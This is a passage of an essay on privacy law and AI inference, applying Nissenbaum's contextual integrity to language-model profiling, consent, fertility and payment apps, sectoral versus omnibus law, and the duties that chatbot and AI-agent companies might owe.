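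GraphProfiler's main advance is that it links over 98% of its predictions to particular posts. When the researchers removed the cited posts, the success rate fell substantially more than when they removed the same number at random. Engelmann and Nissenbaum complain that nobody can hold models like the Instagram one to account for why their data are relevant. With GraphProfiler, an outsider can read the cited posts and judge whether they are relevant. A user could also delete only the few posts that reveal personal information.

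Few people could tell, unaided, which posts would let a language model infer personal information. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the US to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

### Whether a false inference does less harm

Showing that a model is unreliable does not protect the people it classifies. An employer who buys a list of "depressed" applicants may reject everyone on it, including those who have never been ill. Of every 60 observations that the Instagram model flagged, 23 were false alarms.

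A true inference exposes something that a person may have chosen to keep private, and the employer can't be made to forget it. A false one exposes no secret, but the applicant may never hear of it, and she might have to reveal her medical history to correct it. Both can violate privacy as Nissenbaum defines it, whereas only the true one would if privacy meant secrecy. A claim about an applicant's health passes from a data company to an employer on the same terms whether or not it is true. This argument applies her theory to a question that she treats only briefly. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that companies should have to show that their computations do no harm, including "actuarial harms" to "the unlucky false positives and false negatives".

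Data brokers invented the marketing category "rural everlasting" because it was useful to advertisers. It covers older, less educated people with little money who live in the country. Labels like this are neither true nor false in the ordinary sense, but Nissenbaum thinks they need the same scrutiny as a label like "heart disease", since people given either kind are singled out for different treatment.

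Weak inferences can also be profitable. As Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out, US insurers often use credit scores to set premiums, on the theory that people who manage money well also drive safely. An insurer needs this to be true only on average, so a careful driver with a poor credit score pays a higher premium. Conceptual overfitting is therefore a reason to restrict inferences as well as to doubt them.

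### Solove's case against sensitive data

The legal scholar Daniel Solove is the main opponent here. Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite his 2023 article *Data Is What Data Does* for the view that AI can infer sensitive facts from nearly any data. Its subtitle proposes regulation based on harm and risk "instead of sensitive data". Solove restated his criticism of existing law in October in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), arguing that inference undermines privacy law in two ways: companies learn things their privacy notices never mentioned, and deciding which data to classify as sensitive becomes "nearly impossible".

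Solove cites an overview of 327 studies of inference. He also cites separate results in which researchers used Facebook likes to infer race with 95% accuracy, political party with 85% and drug use with 65%. The last figure is modest for a yes-or-no question, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum would probably ask how the researchers defined and measured each trait. But Solove's conclusion does not depend on AI being able to infer everything. Target could infer pregnancy from purchases of unscented lotion, scent-free soap, cotton balls and vitamins. If the law counts such purchases as health data, almost any data may become sensitive, but if it does not, a shop can learn about its customers' health without handling any protected data.

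Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede much of this. They write that AI poses "unprecedented challenges" to privacy regulation, and that even appropriate flows "still may yield inappropriate data flows" through clever inferences. For example, a patient, a shopper and a forum member could each share information on proper terms, and a company could still infer something from it that the company should not know. Nissenbaum had seen this danger to her own theory by 2019. She and three colleagues were then developing a concept of "origin" because information type might no longer be a reliable basis for protection. She and Engelmann propose keeping information types but regulating the other four parameters too.

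The language model results support Solove's view that lawmakers can no longer sort collected data into sensitive and ordinary. A complaint about traffic doesn't belong on any list of sensitive data, but it can reveal where someone lives. The type of information still matters for the facts that a company infers, because a regulator assessing harm and risk, as Solove proposes, has to know whether a shop has inferred a pregnancy or a taste for jazz. A law could restrict how companies use inferred pregnancies, whatever data they came from. Enforcing it would be difficult, because regulators can more easily find out what a company collects than what it infers.

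### Inferences about the present and the future

An AI system may also predict something that has not happened yet. Alexis Shore Ingber of Syracuse University and Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan presented a survey of 598 people about such predictions at the June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, according to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's summary. Respondents rated scenarios that differed in the type of information, the recipient and the "data distance", or how far an AI output seems from the person's present life. The recipients included advertisers, government agencies, technology firms and medical teams.

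People rated flows of AI outputs to these recipients as more appropriate when the outputs were about the present or near future than when they were about the distant future, especially when the information concerned identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of outputs about times closer to the present. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, respondents who were more resigned to losing control of their data rated the flows as less appropriate overall, so resignation is a poor sign of approval. The scenarios described uses in the public interest, so the ratings may not apply to commercial uses.

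Nissenbaum's five parameters don't include time, though an evaluator could treat "has heart disease" and "will probably develop heart disease" as different types of information. A healthy patient may see a prediction of heart disease as remote, but a doctor needs it to prevent the disease, so the purposes of healthcare could justify a flow that the patient finds strange. An employer who receives the same prediction could not appeal to those purposes.

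## Why consent fails and what sector-specific rules would do

An employer who bought a prediction of heart disease might instead argue that the patient had consented. In the US, it would often be enough that the patient had once accepted an app's privacy policy that mentioned sharing data with "partners". Many American companies aren't covered by any sector-specific privacy law. The main check on them is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has mostly used the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices to make companies follow their own privacy policies. Nissenbaum and colleagues complain in *The Great Regulatory Dodge* that such a policy can permit virtually anything.

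They object that notice and consent is unworkable because people cannot meaningfully assess the choices companies offer them. Many studies have found that most people cannot negotiate privacy policies or even understand them.

Their other objection would hold even if everyone understood what they accepted. Privacy helps healthcare, education and other contexts function, and it protects people besides the one who clicks "accept", including members of unpopular minorities. The essay does not give this example, but suppose clinics offered a discount to patients who let them sell their records. Most patients might understand the offer and take it. Patients with a stigmatised illness would then have to pay more or risk exposure, and some would stay away from doctors. Healthcare would work less well even though everyone's consent was valid, and shorter, clearer policies would not prevent this.

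Sometimes people have no choice. At the June 2026 symposium, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty of the University of Chicago presented interviews with 19 high school students about the software their schools use. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, the students were mostly comfortable with schools sharing academic data, but about half were uneasy with tools that monitor them. Many of these systems are compulsory, so a student who seems to accept one may only be complying.

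### A survey of chatbot users

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested how much consent matters to 300 ChatGPT users in the US. Each user read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated on a 100-point scale how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them. The researchers randomly varied seven details:

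- who received the conversations, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
- the recipient's location
- the purpose, such as advertising or training AI models
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the user had been asked for consent, merely informed, or not informed
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether someone had removed identifying details

Users who were not informed rated the sharing about four points less appropriate than users who were asked for consent. But users who were only informed gave almost the same ratings as those who were asked, and the 0.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. Ratings were 1.4 points lower when the conversations were not anonymised, and two points lower when identifying details were left in.

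Tran and colleagues conclude that being asked in advance and having personal information removed mattered most to users. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, that people dislike secrecy, because ratings were no better when users were asked than when they were told. The scenarios also did not specify whether the user had agreed. Asking for consent did not make the sharing acceptable either. When a hospital received conversations without identifying details, after users were asked for consent, the estimated rating was only 41 out of 100.

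This supports Nissenbaum's view that consent cannot by itself make a flow appropriate. It is weaker evidence that people cannot assess their choices, because the scenarios did not test this. Almost half the respondents had discussed their health with ChatGPT, although on average they doubted that their conversations would stay private. They may have misjudged the risk or decided that the advice was worth it.

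The survey also found no detectable effect of the recipient or the purpose. This is awkward for her theory, and her own surveys with Martin found that people care about all five parameters. The technology company scored 1.3 points higher than the hospital, with a margin of error of about two points, so the survey was precise enough to rule out a large difference. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may object to any sharing of their chats, whoever receives them. Respondents may also have stopped noticing some details after reading 30 versions of the same paragraph.

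Surveys of this kind cannot test the objection about society. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that preferences collected from users may miss the collective side of privacy.

### Fertility apps and payment apps

US privacy law is largely sectoral, with separate laws for separate fields. Nissenbaum and her co-authors like this approach in principle because the rules can fit the context. In practice, companies use the design of these laws to escape their letter or spirit, which they call a "regulatory dodge".

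Fertility apps such as Flo, Glow, Ovia and Clue record menstrual cycles, body temperature, pregnancy test results, moods and sex drive. HIPAA usually does not protect this information, though users might expect it to. Its privacy rule covers healthcare providers only if they send health information electronically in connection with certain financial or administrative transactions, such as billing an insurer. A company that sells an app directly to its users generally does not bill insurers. HIPAA may apply when someone uses Ovia through an insurer, so the same woman's data can have different protection depending on how she got the app. Nissenbaum and colleagues call this a scoping dodge, because the law defines its scope by types of organisation that no longer match the activity.

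Outside HIPAA, users depend largely on companies' promises. Flo promised to keep health data private, and in 2021 settled FTC allegations that it had shared the data with outside firms, including the analytics services of Facebook and Google. Even a company that keeps its promises can later change its policy. The FTC has begun to apply a 2009 rule on health data breaches to apps that share data without permission, but the rule still allows an app company to share data if the user consents.

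Nissenbaum and her co-authors place these apps in the healthcare context because the apps handle the same kinds of data as a clinic, and their makers promote them as a source of expert insight and know far more than users. The data have also become more dangerous since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, because prosecutors in some states could use them as evidence. Women who know this may avoid the apps or keep the records from their doctors, which harms both the women and healthcare.

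The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), a 1999 law on financial privacy, avoids the scoping problem by covering any company that is significantly engaged in financial activities, including payment apps such as Venmo, Square and Google Pay. Before such a company gives a customer's nonpublic information to an outside firm, it generally has to notify the customer and offer a chance to opt out. But it can share the same information freely with its affiliates, companies under the same ownership.

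This exception made sense for a traditional bank, which would otherwise have had to send a notice whenever it passed details to a sister company that offered another banking service. Google Pay's sister companies include an advertising business, the self-driving car company Waymo and the AI developer Google DeepMind. The essay calls this an exception dodge, since the exception now covers most of the sharing the law was meant to regulate. The exception also rewards mergers, because a company that buys another can use the financial data it acquires without notifying anyone.

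The essay mainly discusses advertising here, but the exception also matters for AI training. GLBA would allow a payment company to give its customers' transactions to an AI laboratory in the same corporate group without telling the customers. The company would have to notify customers and give them time to opt out before sharing the same data with an independent laboratory.

### Why an omnibus law is not enough

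One remedy would be an omnibus law, which covers personal data in general, such as the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The CCPA requires companies to use data in proportion to the purposes they disclose, but it places few limits on those purposes. A company may sell a person's data until she opts out. HIPAA has the opposite default. A hospital needs a patient's detailed written authorisation to sell her records or use them for most marketing, and it cannot refuse to treat her if she declines.

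The EU's GDPR is stricter and by default requires explicit consent for the use of health data. Without exceptions, this rule would obstruct ordinary medicine, because doctors and laboratories constantly exchange patient information. The GDPR therefore has an exception for healthcare, and the CCPA exempts organisations covered by HIPAA or California's medical privacy law. In practice, both omnibus laws leave health to sectoral rules. The EU and California also make it harder for health apps to escape privacy rules by falling outside their scope, since the GDPR's consent rule covers these apps and California has extended its medical privacy law to many of them.

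Nissenbaum and her co-authors also object that omnibus laws rely too heavily on consent and affect so many industries that lobbying may water them down. The GDPR's "legitimate interest" test is a step towards judging information flows by context, but it weighs the interests of individuals, not of society. Sumer made a similar complaint about AI training.

A broad law can also inherit flaws from a narrow one. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as face scans, exempts any financial institution under GLBA, and universities count because they administer student loans. DePaul University used this exemption to defeat a lawsuit over software that monitored its students during online exams, even though the monitoring had nothing to do with lending.

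### A general standard with sectoral rules

The essay's last part proposes applying sectoral laws to activities, so a company that does the work of a clinic would have a clinic's privacy duties, however it earns its money. Exceptions would follow the same principle. For example, a bank could share data with whichever company processes a customer's loan, but not with its own advertising arm.

For the omnibus law, the essay considers several designs:

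- **A gap-filler** would cover whatever sectoral laws leave out, but it would keep any dodges in the laws it exempts.
- **A minimum standard** would let sectoral laws add stronger protection. But some privacy norms encourage information to flow, and a general floor could obstruct them.
- **Safe harbours** would protect companies that follow approved best practices, though an industry might end up writing these to suit itself.
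- **A law on cross-context problems** would cover practices such as wiretapping or targeted advertising, which do not belong to one field.
- **A general standard of contextual integrity** would apply everywhere. Agencies would write detailed rules for common situations, and judges would apply the standard directly to the rest.

Nissenbaum and her co-authors prefer the last design. They expect companies to complain about uncertainty, and they reply that sector-specific rules would settle the most common cases.

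This design answers only part of Diamantis's criticism. Judges would have to apply the general standard where no detailed rule exists, as is the case for many new AI practices. Under the essay's proposal, they could treat industry practice as evidence of a context's norms, alongside surveys, informal norms and professional ethics. A company that changed its practices slowly enough would therefore produce evidence in its own favour. The detailed rules are the stronger half of the proposal, as long as agencies write them before a practice becomes normal.

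### Holding AI companies to their role

Engelmann and Nissenbaum apply similar reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay. Regulators can keep regulating by data type, an approach privacy nihilists would abandon, and also control who receives the information, in what capacity and on what conditions. HIPAA already does this for doctors, mental health professionals and business services.

Lawyers and teachers had duties tied to their roles long before data protection existed, and privacy law can borrow such obligations. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that a company that generates data in its dealings with people should likewise have duties that depend on the capacity in which it acts. They admit that a full account would need more detail than they give. They insist that any new restriction must serve the purposes of its context, as the rules for doctors do. They end by asking why only the companies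 that develop inferential AI should decide which inferences are legitimate.

A general-purpose chatbot that gives medical advice is a hard test of this idea. The following example extends their argument. Suppose a man pastes his blood test results into a chatbot, adds that he drinks more than he has told his doctor, and asks whether his liver is failing. HIPAA probably does not cover the conversation if the chatbot company does not bill insurers, but it probably would if a hospital offered him the same model through its patient website.

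The company acts much like a doctor in both cases, by the tests that Nissenbaum and her co-authors apply to fertility apps. It receives the same facts a doctor would, and the man relies on expertise he cannot check. A rule based on this role could require confidentiality and forbid the company to share the conversation with insurers or employers or use it for advertising.

The man needs confidentiality because of what he has revealed, whether or not the advice is any good. The company could reply that it is more like the publisher of a medical encyclopaedia, because it offers general information and tells its users to see a doctor. But people who read a printed encyclopaedia reveal nothing about themselves to its publisher.

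A more serious difficulty is that he may next ask for a recipe, and then for help with a dispute with his landlord. The company would have given medical, cooking and legal advice in one conversation. It could sort his messages by topic and apply the relevant duties to each, but the sorting would create a record of who had asked about an illness. A simpler rule would apply the strictest relevant duties to the whole conversation. That would restrict the use of many harmless messages, but it would be easier to enforce.

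### Who an AI agent works for

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, make these roles even harder to identify. Nissenbaum, Shvartzshnaider and Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University discussed agents on the opening panel of the June 2026 symposium. Other participants joined in, and the notes in Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's report do not identify the speakers, so none of the points below can be treated as Nissenbaum's own.

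Participants often said that the word "agent" can hide who is acting, whose interests the system serves and where the data go. Treating the system as a person may lead users to overestimate their control and overlook the company's commercial incentives. Participants also discussed how agents complicate the ideas of sender, recipient and permission. Several doubted that existing legal and ethical frameworks were adequate for highly capable agents with broad permissions. Others suggested research on liability, default settings and delegating tasks.

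The argument about roles suggests one answer, though the notes do not record anyone giving it. A lawyer is also an agent, and has a duty of loyalty to the client. Suppose an AI agent books a clinic appointment and passes on the user's symptoms. The company that runs the agent may receive them as well as the clinic. If the company had a lawyer's duties, it could use the symptoms to make the booking but not for its own ends.

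### Ohm's narrower alternative

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, defends laws on narrow categories of sensitive data in his 2015 article *Sensitive Information*. He draws on dozens of existing laws to explain that information is sensitive mainly because it can lead to serious and probable harm. He recommends extending protection to new categories, such as precise location.

Laws that protect a category of data have practical advantages over a contextual standard. A legislature can pass them one at a time, and companies can more easily tell whether they apply. They can also prevent organizations from avoiding a rule by falling outside its scope, since a law on reproductive health data could cover both a fertility app and a hospital. The Illinois biometric law failed DePaul's students because it exempted a type of institution, not because it protected a category of data.

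The weakness of categories is inference, as Target's pregnancy predictions show. Ohm knows this problem well. Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite *What If Everything Reveals Everything?*, a chapter he wrote with Scott Peppet, as a source for the idea they criticise. A law can still use categories to define when it applies, including to facts that companies infer, while the other parameters determine what companies may do. That would combine much of Ohm's clarity with Nissenbaum's attention to context.

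### Adding purpose and dignity

Even a company with a doctor's duties could argue that it should be free to train on the man's conversation. HIPAA lets hospitals use records without the patient's authorisation for routine healthcare operations, and the company could say that training improves its medical advice. The same conversation might also help it sell alcohol. Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) propose in *CA-CI* to add purpose to the five parameters, which would make the difference between these uses explicit. Martin is Nissenbaum's co-author on the surveys, but the proposal is not Nissenbaum's.

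Their example is an AI assistant that helps employees summarise meetings and draft emails. The employer keeps the resulting data for security checks, then uses the same data and model to infer employees' skills and productivity. The people involved are the same, and the information type and transmission principle may appear unchanged, so an evaluator who checked only the five parameters could miss the new use. Nissenbaum can treat "for security checks only" as a transmission principle, but only if the evaluator remembers to include it.

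A company can also describe its purpose so broadly that it covers almost anything. Apthorpe raised this problem at the June 2026 symposium in a talk on data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should collect only the data they need.

The other addition is a minimum standard of dignity. Roemmich and colleagues take it from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten capabilities that a dignified life requires, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. If a practice makes it impossible for people to exercise one of these at a basic level, it violates their dignity, even if local norms permit it. If it impairs a capability in a way that can be remedied, the risk is high and the organisation has to reduce it.

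Setting each threshold would take as much judgment as applying Nissenbaum's three-part test. But a fixed minimum would help with the slow change that worries Diamantis, because a company could not lower it by getting people used to worse treatment.

In slides for a June 2026 conference, Roemmich and colleagues apply both additions to Foodinho, a food delivery company that did not properly disclose how it profiled its riders. A customer's rating of a delivery can serve two purposes, evaluating the company's service and evaluating the rider. They find the second use ambiguous and suggest safeguards, including notice, consent and a way for riders to see and contest their ratings. A rider who needs the job can hardly refuse consent, so the right to contest a rating would probably protect them more.
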